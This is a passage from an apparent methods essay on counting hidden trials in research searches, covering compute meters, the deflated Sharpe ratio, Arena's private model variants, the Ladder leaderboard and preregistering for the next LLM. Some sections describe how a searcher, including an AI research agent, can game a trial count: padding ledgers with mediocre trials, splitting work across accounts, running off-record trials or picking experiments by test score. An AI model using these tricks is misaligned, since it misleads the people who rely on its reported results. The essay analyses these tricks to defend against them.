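| Small neural network | 39 seconds | 9,230 | 3.8 |
| Larger network | 27 minutes | 221 | 2.8 |
| Larger network with features from a language model | 1 hour 54 minutes | 52 | 2.3 |

The threshold for the fastest program is only twice that for the slowest. A receiver who misestimates c_min by a factor of two or three will therefore do little harm, at least when noise is thin-tailed.

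If a project has both short and long runs, the ceiling on its number of trials is far above the true count. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (Chavarro Polania, 2026) tests settings for training small language models and classifies all 613 runs by purpose, machine and time limit. The limits range from two minutes to 24 hours and add up to roughly 530 hours. A reader who knew only that total and the two-minute minimum would calculate a ceiling of about 16,000 trials, 26 times the real number. The average best result from noise would be 4.0 standard deviations for 16,000 trials, compared with 3.1 for 613.

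In Chavarro Polania's breakdown, twenty-four runs lasted 12 or 24 hours each and used about four-fifths of the total time. If the reader could confirm that each was a single trial, the remaining hours would leave room for only about 3,000 more. An itemised meter reading can therefore set a much lower ceiling on the number of trials than a total can.

### The expected best of n, and how seldom papers report n

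Researchers who tune a model try different hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, and report the best version. A method that had a hundred attempts may look better than an equally good rival that had five. Dodge and colleagues proposed reporting the expected best score as a function of the number of attempts.

Their formula needs only the scores that the search has already produced. If one random trial scores at most v with probability P(V ≤ v), then n independent trials all score at most v with probability P(V ≤ v)^n. The chance that the best score is exactly v is this figure minus the chance that all n fall below v. The expected best is therefore

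E[best of n] = Σ v × [P(V ≤ v)^n − P(V < v)^n],

where the sum runs over the observed scores and the probabilities are the shares of trials at or below each one. For five trials that scored 70, 72, 74, 76 and 78, the expected score is 74 for one attempt, 75.6 for the best of two and 77.2 for the best of five. The last figure is below the observed best of 78 because the formula treats the five scores as a sample from which the same score can come up twice.

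The number of trials could change which model scored higher. On one sentiment task, logistic regression had the higher expected score with fewer than ten trials, and a neural network did with more. Dodge and colleagues also used the calculation to estimate how many trials had produced a published score. For a well-known question-answering model whose paper had not reported its search, the expected best score reached the published figure after 55 trials, or about 18 days of computing on one GPU. The estimate assumes random search, so researchers with good intuition may have needed far fewer trials.

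The formula describes scores that can really improve, whereas the figures for pure noise assume that they can't. Most tuning involves both real improvement and noise. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed large collections of tuning runs that recorded both the score used for selection and the score on separate test data. Among runs where tuning had found at least a small real improvement at some point, the final choice was as good on the test data as any earlier favourite in about 60%, and worse than the settings the search had started with in about 10%. A correction that treats all variation between trials as luck would be too strict for most such searches, but a reader without separate test data can't tell which ones.

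Dodge and colleagues checked fifty randomly chosen papers from EMNLP 2018, a conference on natural language processing. They found that 74% of the papers reported at least some of the best-performing hyperparameters, but only 10% reported the number of trials and 14% reported running times.

Recent figures are not directly comparable. In the survey of autonomous research agents described earlier, 67% of the systems stated their number of attempts, but developers of such systems have an unusual reason to discuss it. Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, knew of no earlier AI agent for finding trading strategies that corrected its results for its own trial count. Some newer trading papers are more careful. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) keeps a ledger that had reached 1,620 trials by the end of its exploratory work. *QuantCortex* (2026) has an incomplete trial history,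 so it presents its results as conditional on the strategies in the study and does not claim to correct for the whole search.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Finance has a standard way of including the number of trials in the test itself. Analysts evaluate a trading strategy with a backtest, which simulates its performance on past prices. They often summarise the result as a Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) points out that computers let analysts backtest millions of strategies, and that ignoring the number of trials leads to over-optimistic expectations.

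Their method compares the reported strategy with the best of N strategies that have no skill. The benchmark is

SR₀ = √V × [(1 − γ)Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γΦ⁻¹(1 − 1/(Ne))].

Here V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across trials, Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve, e is about 2.718, and γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant, about 0.577. The bracket approximates the average best of N noise results and is about 2.5 for 100 trials and 3.9 for 10,000. For a single trial, the benchmark is zero.

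The deflated Sharpe ratio then expresses how confident one can be that the strategy beats this benchmark, on a scale from 0 to 1:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀)√(T − 1) / √(1 − γ₃SR + (γ₄ − 1)SR²/4)].

SR is the reported Sharpe ratio, and T is the number of returns used to calculate it. The denominator adjusts for returns that are lopsided (γ₃, the skewness) or prone to extremes (γ₄, the kurtosis). A common requirement is a value of at least 0.95.

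Gençay had an AI agent propose a hundred strategies for trading American shares and recorded every evaluation. The best of the 102 recorded trials had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69 on the data used for the search, compared with 1.15 for holding all the shares. Correcting for 102 trials set the benchmark at 1.21 and gave a deflated Sharpe ratio of 0.86, so the strategy failed the test. On later data, its Sharpe ratio fell to 0.18.

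With the same spread of scores, the strategy would have passed at about 0.98 if it had been the best of ten trials. If the receiver had known only that there were at most 10,000 trials, the figure would have been about 0.37. A loose ceiling has little effect on a very strong result, but it can make a borderline one look worthless.

The receiver also needs V, which a meter does not provide. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* calculates V from the sampling error of a single Sharpe ratio, (1 + SR²/2)/(T − 1), which requires only the reported result and the length of the data. With 545 trials and 139 days of returns, the benchmark for one strategy is 0.26 per day, or more than 4 per year, and none of the strategies comes close. The shortage of data matters far more here than the exact number of trials. Using all 1,620 trials would raise the benchmark only to about 0.29, while having 1,000 days of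 returns would lower the benchmark for 545 trials to about 0.10.

Calculating V this way also removes an opportunity for manipulation. In a later paper, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), Gençay shows that a searcher can lower the benchmark by adding mediocre trials when V comes from the trials themselves. A trial with an average score reduces the measured spread, and this outweighs the effect of the higher count. For a ledger of N trials, the benchmark changes by a proportion of about

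−(1/2N)(1 − 1/ln N),

which is negative once N exceeds e. When Gençay inserted thirty near-average trials into twelve recorded searches, the benchmark fell by a median of 0.18 in annual Sharpe ratio. Setting a minimum for V in advance reduced the fall to 0.05, and a rule that the benchmark could never go down eliminated it. A sender could thus run extra trials, disclose every one of them and still make his best result look stronger.

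Correcting for the number of trials does not fix a faulty backtest. Gençay's earlier paper includes a strategy that used the next day's returns. It had a Sharpe ratio of about 35 and a deflated Sharpe ratio of 1.00.

### Trials that resemble one another

The figures so far are for independent trials, but an agent that refines one idea runs many similar ones. The effective number of trials is the number of independent trials that would have about the same chance of producing a good result by luck.

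In the later paper, Gençay estimates this for searches of about a hundred trading strategies. One measure, the Kish size, uses the average correlation ρ between pairs of trials:

N_eff = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

One measure gives 10 to 32 effective trials for a search of a hundred. Another, based on how many separate patterns account for the variation in returns, gives 6 to 8. The searches contained 22 to 44 distinct hypotheses. A hundred trials therefore count as anything from 6 to 44, depending on the definition. The average best result from noise ranges from 1.3 to 2.2 standard deviations, compared with 2.5 for a hundred independent trials.

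The choice of measure matters because the same average correlation can arise in different ways. Suppose a hundred trials consist of twenty ideas, each run five times with identical results. The average correlation is 0.04, the Kish size is 20, and the best result behaves like the best of twenty independent trials. Now suppose all hundred trials differ, but every pair has a correlation of 0.04. The Kish size is again 20, but the average best result from noise is about 2.46 standard deviations, almost the same as for a hundred independent trials. A receiver who used 20 in the second case would set the bar much too low.

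Gençay's searches are closer to the first case, since in most of them 40% to 70% of the strategies nearly duplicated an earlier one. But Gençay kept the full count during the search and calculated the effective number only afterwards. A searcher who can weaken the correction by producing near-copies has a reason to produce them.

*VST* (2026), which describes agents that exchange trading ideas, also uses the full count. It treats 852 related portfolios as independent and notes that this makes the benchmark an upper bound. Forty-seven portfolios still exceeded it, though fewer than one would be expected to do so from noise alone. Some of them may owe their results to the same luck, but 16 of the 20 portfolios the agents selected also made money on data not used to select them, while the median portfolio lost money.

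A receiver with only a meter reading is safest correcting for the full ceiling on the number of trials. The Bonferroni threshold is valid however the trials are related, though it is stricter than necessary when they are similar. To claim a lower effective number, the sender would have to show what the trials were, which a meter doesn't record.

### Who holds the meter

An author can time the runs on their own computer and add up the times. This is free, but the reader has to trust the clock and the list of machines. Hardware readings in a signed report, as in K-Veritas, make an individual entry harder to invent, but they don't show that the author had no other computer.

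A cloud provider's records are more credible, because the provider measures use for billing and has no stake in the result. *Governing Through the Cloud (2024)* examines what providers could verify for regulators. It considers it highly feasible for them to record customers' use, and feasible to estimate the computing behind large training jobs. Providers currently cannot verify the details of a job without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider could therefore certify that an account used 100 accelerator-hours in March, which is all the ceiling requires, but not whether those hours went into 200 trials or one. The total would also include idle time on rented machines, which makes the ceiling looser but still valid.

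The certificate covers one account with one provider. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that developers could split their work among several providers to avoid regulation, and proposes combining the providers' records. An author who wants a low ceiling could split work the same way, and could also borrow a colleague's account.

The AI model's provider meters usage separately. Gençay's searches cost about $1.80 per hundred strategies with GPT-4.1 and about $6.80 with Claude Sonnet 5, so an $18 bill would cover about 1,000 strategies with GPT-4.1 or 265 with Claude Sonnet 5. The bill is a useful check on the number of trials when the agent proposes them one at a time, but the agent can also write one script that tries thousands.

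A meter inside the chip would depend less on the owner's honesty. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes such a system so that governments can detect large training runs that break agreed rules. Software built into the chip would occasionally save a hash of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) held in the chip's memory. The owner would have to keep a transcript of each training run, and inspectors would check that the training it describes could have produced the hashed weights. They would also examine a random sample of chips for tampering.

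Part of this reasoning applies to counting trials. In Shavit's scheme, chip owners show that they did not carry out a forbidden run partly by proving what else their chips ran. An author could likewise account for every metered hour to show that no time was left for hidden trials.

But the proposed log would be far too sparse to count short trials. In Shavit's worked examples, each chip saves its weights about once every ten days. A search of 200 half-hour trials on one chip would have only a 34% chance of leaving any entry. Shavit also excludes consumer graphics cards and would like to exempt some chips for education and small-scale research, where many short experiments take place. A tamper-resistant counter of operating hours would be more useful than these snapshots for setting a ceiling on the number of trials.

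Whoever measures the compute, someone has to decide what counts toward the total. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) address this in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, for laws that apply only to AI models whose development used more than a certain amount of compute. A developer who wants to stay below the limit has the same incentive to undercount as an author who wants to appear to have run few trials. They argue for counting all the compute the developer used to arrive at the final system. Some earlier guidelines would leave out repeated computations and discarded branches of development, which Casper and colleagues consider a loophole. This exclusion would defeat the purpose of a trial count, because the discarded branches are the unfavourable trials.

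They also recommend an itemised report that describes each activity, its purpose and how the developer calculated its compute use. They count formal partners as part of the developer, so that splitting a project among several companies doesn't lower its compute total. Both rules would suit research papers. Their exemption for freely available models is more of a problem, because an author could pick the most favourable of many public models without having trained any of them.

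### Where the ceiling fails

The ceiling is most informative when every reportable result needs a substantial amount of computing. Re-analysing stored data needs almost none. If a regression takes a hundredth of a second, 100 hours allow 36 million of them. The best of 36 million results from pure noise averages about 5.5 standard deviations, while an honest study with a p-value of 0.001 reaches about 3.1. A receiver who corrected for that many trials would reject nearly everything, although a sender needs less than half a second to run forty regressions and choose the best.

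Gunsilius and colleagues' timings showed that an agent's own thinking can take far longer than the regressions, which makes the meter reading even less informative.

Experiments that use a lot of compute can have the same weakness at the evaluation stage. Suppose that training a model takes half an hour and saves twenty intermediate versions. Testing each version takes seconds, and the author can score it with any of five accuracy measures, so one training run offers a hundred results to choose from. Half an hour would be the right minimum for a training run, but it would be too high for a trial. The receiver can use the half-hour minimum for trials only if a fixed rule determines which version and which measure count.

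Training runs can also use less compute than expected. A sender can stop an unpromising run after two minutes and put the remaining time into a better candidate, as some automated tuning methods do by design. The abandoned run still influenced the choice, so it counts as a trial, and the minimum time per trial is two minutes. If a small model uses only a fifth of a chip's capacity, five may fit on the chip at once, each taking little longer than it would alone. Each trial then uses about a fifth of the chip time of a single run. A faster chip reduces the time per trial further, so the minimum has to be based on the hardware that the meter covers.

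The ceiling still holds when one large job contains many trials, because the meter counts all the time the job uses. However, treating the number of jobs on a bill as the number of trials is a mistake, and is no safer than doing so with K-Veritas's invocations.

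## Counting attempts at the test: leaderboards and instruments not yet available

Logs and meters depend on someone watching the machines where the agent works, but whoever controls the test can count attempts without doing so. Suppose a company holds the answers to a test and gives out only scores. A researcher can train a thousand models on computers nobody knows about, but he has to submit a model to learn how it does on the test. The models he never submits don't inflate the score of the one he reports, because he had no test scores for choosing between them. Only the submissions need counting, and the company receives them all.

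### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, now Arena, is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site ranks the models from these votes with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of ranking players from the results of their games. Each language model i has a strength π_i, and i beats j with probability π_i/(π_i + π_j). On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64% of the time.

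Developers can enter unreleased models under code names. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues reported that some developers entered many variants, saw the scores in private and published only the best. Between January and March 2025, the researchers collected about 5,800 of the site's comparisons and asked the unnamed models who had trained them. They attributed 27 variants to Meta, all from the run-up to its Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the site's separate image leaderboard. Google had ten variants, and academic laboratories had none. According to the paper's conference abstract, the developer with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

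These counts rely on the models' own answers about who made them. Some variants identified Meta as their maker only once or twice, and such answers can be misleading. For example, several models that identified themselves as ChatGPT were part of the site's own experiments with routing requests to other companies' models. The counts could also be too low, because the sample could easily have missed variants that seldom appeared.

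The size of the advantage is also in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper gives inconsistent figures, with a gain of about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. In a real test, they entered two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

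LMArena objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends entirely on how much the variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Its own simulation put the gain from luck at about 11 points after 50 variants with 3,000 votes. It also pointed out that the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores did not disagree.

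That last point is correct, but a developer who can publish the higher of two noisy scores gains on average even when the difference is not significant. The published intervals imply that chance variation in each copy's score had a standard deviation of about 11 points. The better of two identical copies would then score about 6 points too high on average, and the best of 27 about 22. More votes per variant would shrink this excess, which is consistent with the platform's figure of 11.

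Luck therefore can't produce a gain of 100 points, which would require variants that differ in quality. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the platform, argues that choosing among such variants is no problem, because a benchmark is supposed to help developers find their best model. The chosen variant's score is accurate for that variant, but a reader who compares it with the score of a rival that entered once is partly comparing how many chances each developer had.

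The chosen variant may also be better at winning votes than at anything else. Willison (2025) quotes the platform as saying that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later said the Llama 4 team had used different models for different benchmarks. A count of variants would not reveal such a substitution, so someone has to check that the tested model is the one the public gets.

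### A count that readers never saw

The platform didn't need to estimate any of these numbers because it ran every comparison, but leaderboard readers can't use a count it doesn't publish. In its reply, the platform says it has helped Cohere, where several of Singh's co-authors work, evaluate nine unreleased models since January 2025, but it gives no figure for Meta. It also removed comparisons involving private variants from the datasets it released, so outsiders could count variants only by asking the chatbots.

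Singh and colleagues recommended publishing the score of every variant, including withdrawn ones, and limiting each developer to a fixed number of variants, for example three at a time. They have an interest in the rules because Cohere's models compete on the leaderboard, but a requirement to publish every score would apply to Cohere too.

In its reply, the platform instead planned that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the score as provisional until 2,000 fresh votes had come in after the release. The rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), dated April 30, go further in one respect. Under them, Arena marks the score of any model that was on the site before its release as preliminary until "enough" fresh votes arrive, regardless of how many variants the developer tested.

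Fresh votes are a good way to correct for luck because the developer chose a variant before anyone cast them. If the site calculates the score from fresh votes alone, the bias disappears, and nobody needs to know how many variants there were. If it combines 2,000 fresh votes with 2,000 old ones, about half the bias remains.

Fresh votes don't equalize the number of attempts, though. Under the April rules, developers may still test several variants, receive the results privately and withdraw an unreleased model during testing. They can't stop a test once the model is public. A later version of the rules, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these terms. Neither version requires the site to publish how many variants a developer tried, and the entries in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* from late April to late October 2026 don't include these counts.

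Each attempt also gives the developer information about the test. The site shares conversations with the developers of unreleased models, who can train on them. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to human voters. Still, a host who wants to limit the harm from repeated attempts has to consider what participants learn from each one.

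### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a leaderboard that limits what participants learn. It is for prediction contests like those Kaggle hosts. Participants receive examples without the answers and submit predictions as often as the host allows. A public leaderboard shows their scores on some of the examples, and the host keeps the rest for the final ranking.

An ordinary leaderboard of this kind is easy to exploit. Suppose it scores yes-or-no answers on 4,000 examples, and a participant submits 400 lists of random guesses. Each list is wrong about half the time, and the luckiest about 47.7% of the time. The participant can do much better by taking the roughly 200 lists that were wrong less than half the time and submitting their majority answer for each example. This new list should be wrong only about 43% of the time on the leaderboard, although it would still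 be wrong about half the time on other examples.

Correcting for the number of attempts would not catch him. Under the Bonferroni correction from the previous section, with 401 attempts, any error rate below about 47% would count as a real improvement on guessing. The correction allows for trials that resemble one another, but it assumes that earlier scores did not shape later trials, and his last attempt used all 400 earlier scores.

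The Ladder stores the best error rate it has reported to each participant and requires a minimum improvement, η. It calculates each submission's error rate on the hidden answers. If this is lower than the stored rate by more than η, the Ladder reports the new rate, rounded to the nearest multiple of η, and stores it. Otherwise it reports the old rate again. For example, if η is one percentage point and the stored rate is 20%, submissions with error rates of 19.4% and 35% both get the answer 20%. A submission with an error rate of 18% gets the answer 18%.

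For k submissions and n hidden answers, Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the announced rate differs from the true error rate of the participant's best submission by at most a constant times

(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

On an ordinary leaderboard, the attack with random lists produces an error proportional to √(k/n). In the Ladder's error bound, the number of submissions appears only inside a logarithm, so increasing it raises the bound very little. Blum and Hardt show that no method can guarantee an error smaller than about √(log(k)/n).

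A participant can react only to the error rate he sees on the leaderboard, and under the Ladder that rate mostly stays the same. An error rate can't fall below zero, so with a margin of five percentage points the announced rate can change only about twenty times, whether he submits a thousand lists or a million. The whole history of announcements can be recorded as when the rate changed and what it changed to. For a given strategy, with k submissions and a margin of η, there are at most about (4k/η)^(1/η + 2) such histories, so there are at most that many submissions he could have arrived at.

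Blum and Hardt then apply a correction like Bonferroni's to all of these possible submissions. This is workable because the required margin for luck depends on the logarithm of the number of possible submissions, and that logarithm grows only with the logarithm of k. On the ordinary leaderboard, just learning whether each of 400 lists beat 50% allows 2^400 different histories, far too many to correct for with 4,000 answers.

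The full version of the bound gives the following guarantees, if the host chooses the margin that makes them as tight as possible:

| Hidden answers | Submissions | Largest gap between announced and true error rate, with 95% probability |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1,000 | 22 percentage points |
| 4,000 | 1,000,000 | 26 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 3.5 percentage points |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 4.1 percentage points |

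The Ladder's guarantee weakens only slightly with a thousand times as many submissions, but for 4,000 answers it is too weak to rank anyone. The Ladder did much better in practice when Blum and Hardt attacked a leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. Its announced rate stayed within what luck alone would give the best of as many random lists as were submitted, while the ordinary leaderboard's rate became badly wrong.

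For this experiment, Blum and Hardt used a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, equal to the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. If the two submissions disagree on a tenth of 4,000 examples, the margin is about half a percentage point. Blum and Hardt call this rule heuristic because their proof does not cover it. They also applied it to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle contest, and the ranking hardly changed. This shows that the Ladder does little damage to a contest without inflated scores. Because that contest had shown little sign of inflation, the test could not show how much the Ladder helps to correct it.

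The main weakness is that a participant can open several accounts and combine what he learns from them. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the number of hidden answers the host needs for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a more conservative design that doesn't assume one account per participant. It uses one Ladder for each rank instead of one for each team.

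### Committing to a model that does not exist yet

Researchers sometimes use a language model as a measuring instrument, to classify texts or judge answers, and they can reword the prompt until the model gives the result they want. Preregistration normally works because the data don't exist when the researcher commits to a plan. But a released model is already available, so nobody can tell whether the researcher tried the plan on it before committing.

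*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) proposes that researchers preregister an analysis for a model that has not yet been released. They develop the analysis on current models, then publicly register the prompts, settings, statistical test and a rule for which future models are eligible. They run the registered analysis on the first eligible model released afterwards, so none of their earlier trials used that model.

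This protects the result only if a prompt that misleads one model often fails to mislead the next. Thomas and colleagues tested this on 20 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, with 11 combinations of prompt and settings. In one task, the models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were AI-generated. The researchers assumed the true share was zero because the reviews predate public chatbots, and they counted a result of 3% or more as false. In the other task, the models judged which day had fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. They should have picked the second day half the time, and the researchers counted a result of 53% or more as false.

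| | Peer reviews | Food diaries |
|---|---|---|
| False results on one model | 23 | 44 |
| Of these, absent on the next model | 17 (74%) | 32 (73%) |
| Absent in the preregistered run | 1 of 1 | 5 of 6 |

The last row comes from a test in which Thomas and colleagues applied the method to their own experiment. They registered it on March 25, 2026, six days before the first eligible model, Grok 4.20, came out. They also considered a researcher who registers the prompt that had misled the latest model most, or the one that had misled past models most often. Even then, at least 60% of the false results disappeared. In a separate check on food diaries with a real difference between the days, repeating the measurement with the next model confirmed the effect about as often as repeating it with the same model.

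The diary figures need care because the threshold for a false result was so low. In the published results, 24% of all usable combinations of model and prompt reached the 53% threshold. Prompts that had just produced a false result did so again on the next model 27% of the time, only slightly more often than the overall rate. A conventional test at the 5% level would require 59%, which only two of the 184 usable results reached, and neither recurred. For the peer reviews, 12% of all combinations gave a false result, but the rate was 26% for prompts that had just given one on the previous model, which suggests that some prompts do mislead successive models.

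This would most likely happen because the models are similar. In the published results for both tasks, the false result recurred in 7 of the 11 cases where the next model came from the same developer, and in 11 of the 56 other cases. The 11 same-developer cases come from only two pairs of releases, so the difference could be peculiar to those models. When Thomas and colleagues looked at each developer's models separately, at least half of the false results disappeared, but these samples were small too. A researcher who registers a single developer's models should probably get less credit than one who accepts the next release from any of four developers.

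Waiting for a new model without registering a plan would not help, because the researcher could search for a misleading prompt as soon as the model came out. Four of the six models released after the registration gave a false result with at least one of the 11 prompts.

A researcher could also register many plans and report only the one that worked. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on registries to block near-duplicates and eventually make the plans public. If the researcher can register only one plan at a time, he has to wait between trials. The 20 models came out over less than ten months, so he would get about two attempts a month, compared with hundreds an hour for an agent that searches freely.

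The release date also does not fully guarantee that nobody has used a model earlier. Developers' staff have access before release, and Arena's visitors talk to unreleased models that appear under code names. Running a planned search before release would be hard for an outsider, but not for a researcher with a partner at the developer.

### What each method needs

The methods place the point of control in different hands:

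| Method | What the reader has to trust | Main cost | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing every attempt | The host reports all attempts and links each one to the right participant | Developers have to reveal versions they abandoned | Tests whose host sees every attempt |
| The Ladder | The host keeps the answers secret and stops participants from using many accounts | Participants don't learn about small improvements, and the host needs many hidden answers | Contests with a fixed set of hidden answers |
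| Waiting for the next model | The registry's dates are right, and the researcher had no early access or unreported plans | A median wait of 10 days, and an instrument the researcher hasn't been able to try out | Studies in which a language model produces or labels the data |

Publishing every attempt depends most on the host's honesty, because a host may not want to embarrass the developers whose models draw visitors. Waiting for the next model requires the least trust in any single party, since anyone can compare the date of a public registration with the date of a release. Of the three, only the Ladder makes the number of attempts nearly irrelevant to the accuracy of the announced score, but it would not stop a developer from submitting a model tailored to the contest.

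The AI research agents in Luo and colleagues' study chose among their own experiments by test score. A host who holds the answers and doesn't return a score for every candidate also prevents this.

Many analyses have no such point of control. Once a survey is public, anyone can download it and run a thousand regressions, and the insurer in Ashton's example owned the records that its analysts searched. A data owner could create a point of control by withholding part of the data and testing submitted analyses on it. Blum and Hardt suggest using the Ladder in this way to track scientific progress on important public datasets. This would work only for data the owner has not yet released, and it would leave every researcher a smaller sample to explore.

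## Trials that never reach the record

An off-record trial leaves no entry in the record the receiver sees. A researcher who works with public data can run such trials outside any log, sandbox or meter. The receiver can't count them, but she can estimate how likely they are and adjust her belief in the reported result.

### Five ways a trial can go missing

| Kind of trial | Experiment log | Sandbox ledger | Compute record |
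|---|---|---|---|
| Runs on another machine | Not shown | Not shown | Shown only if the meter covers that machine |
| Cheaper stand-ins for the real experiment | Shown only if the log counts them as runs | Shown if they happen inside the sandbox, but not as trials | Adds very little to the total |
| Trials spread over several agents or identities | Each log shows only its own share | Shown if all the agents use one sandbox | Shown if they share an account |
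| Trials labelled as debugging | Shown, but outside the count | Shown | Included in the total |
| Knowledge of the data gained in training | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

Trials run on another machine tend to be missing from the log together. If a log missed one trial in ten at random, a search of twenty trials would still leave about eighteen entries, and the receiver would know that a search had taken place. If the sender ran the whole search on a second computer, the log would contain none of the twenty. A log that records 90% of all trials is therefore of little use if the other 10% are the complete searches of a few senders.

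Unrecorded stand-ins for full runs, such as runs on a small part of the data, do less damage than unrecorded full runs, and some do none. Suppose a sender tries twenty independent specifications on a tenth of the data, then runs only the best one on the full data, and the log records only that last run. If no effect exists, the recorded run comes out significant about 14% of the time, compared with the nominal 5% for a single test and 64% for the best of twenty on the full data.

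An agent can also ask a language model to predict an experiment's result without running the experiment. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on how 269 proposed changes to machine-learning programs would affect the programs' scores. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the direction correctly 82% of the time. The team estimated that choosing the change it ranked highest would yield about 70% of the gain from the best change. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that predicts results before running experiments, which converged six times as fast.

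A count of runs would leave out every idea an agent rejects by predicting its result, but the receiver doesn't need to correct for those ideas. The prediction comes from general experience, as an expert's hunch does, so it can't favor ideas that happen to fit noise in data the model has never seen. However, Bansal and colleagues' tasks were past Kaggle competitions with public leaderboards, so the models may have seen some of the results in training.

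When several agents share a search, each log can be complete and still mislead the reader. Someone who ran twenty of Miao and colleagues' agents on one question and showed only the most favourable log would disclose 100 trials in full and omit 1,900. The same problem can arise without anyone intending it, as when twenty unrelated teams each run one trial and only the successful team publishes.

The label "debugging" is a problem because researchers look harder for bugs when a result disappoints them. Vaccaro notes that people who run experiments on AI models often refine a prompt in response to the outputs, which blurs the line between a pilot and the real test. A receiver can count every run that displayed a result, whatever its label. *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (2026) avoids the problem by barring the agents that rebuild and check each paper's data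 from estimating the treatment's effect on any outcome. An agent also finalizes the list of alternative analyses before anyone runs one. The agents can correct errors freely because they never see whether a correction helps the result.

Knowledge gained in training is the hardest kind to detect, because the agent runs nothing that a log could record. A model that has read about a dataset, or about later events, can choose a winning analysis on the first attempt. The survey *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026) describes a model that named COVID-19 as a risk when it read company earnings calls from 2019. *DatedGPT* (2026) measures the effect by comparing models trained only on text from before each test year with a later model that had seen the whole period. A strategy based on news headlines had a Sharpe ratio of 3.20 with the earlier models and 3.65 with the later one. In another family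 of models the ratio rose from 0.86 to 1.46, and a third family showed no such pattern.

The receiver can test for this kind of knowledge herself. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) does so by giving a model only a company's name and a date and asking which way the outcome went. A model with no memory of the event should decline to answer, so a confident answer suggests memorization.

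### What suspicion does to a logged success

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a trial succeeds 80% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. The log lists one trial, which succeeded. If the log is complete, the receiver's probability that the claim is true is 0.8/(0.8 + 0.05) ≈ 0.94.

Suppose that one sender in ten first runs twenty independent trials on another machine, then repeats a successful one where the log records it. The repeat uses the same data and code, so it is certain to succeed again. Among these senders, those with a true claim almost always get at least one success in the twenty trials, and those with a false claim get one 64% of the time. Averaged over all senders, a true claim produces a logged success with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82, and a false claim with probability 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.64 = 0.109. The receiver's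 belief that the claim is true falls to 0.82/0.929, or about 0.88.

| Share of senders who search off the record | Belief if they run 20 hidden trials | Belief if they search without limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| 10% | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| 50% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| All | 0.61 | 0.50 |

The share of senders who search matters more than how long they search. If one in ten searches, even unlimited searching can't push her belief below 0.85, because most successes still come from senders who ran a single trial. But searchers are overrepresented among senders with a success to report, making up 18% of them if each searcher runs twenty hidden trials.

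A stricter significance level helps only against short searches. If a reader requires a p-value below 0.001, twenty hidden trials of a false claim will produce a success about 2% of the time, but an unlimited search will still eventually produce one. To decide how strict to be, the reader therefore needs an upper limit on the number of hidden trials, which a compute meter can provide.

### Fresh data

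Hidden trials do this damage because the logged run repeats a result the sender has already seen. If he has to do the logged run on data he didn't use in his search, a false claim succeeds only 5% of the time, however many trials he ran beforehand. The receiver's belief in the claim after a success is then 0.94 again, and she doesn't need to know whether he searched.

The earlier search can even help her, since it removes some false claims before the test. Fa and Culjak argue that further analysis of one dataset mostly reshuffles which hypotheses look supported, but a hypothesis that looks supported after the reshuffling can still be tested on new data and fail.

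The logged run has to change whatever the search exploited. If the sender tried forty random seeds, he needs a new seed, and someone else should choose it after he has committed to his code, because otherwise he could try new seeds in private too. If he tried forty prompts on one language model, new answers from the same model will probably repeat the quirk that made the chosen prompt work. Thomas and colleagues propose waiting for the next model, which deals with that case. If a model may remember the outcome, the data have to come from after its training.

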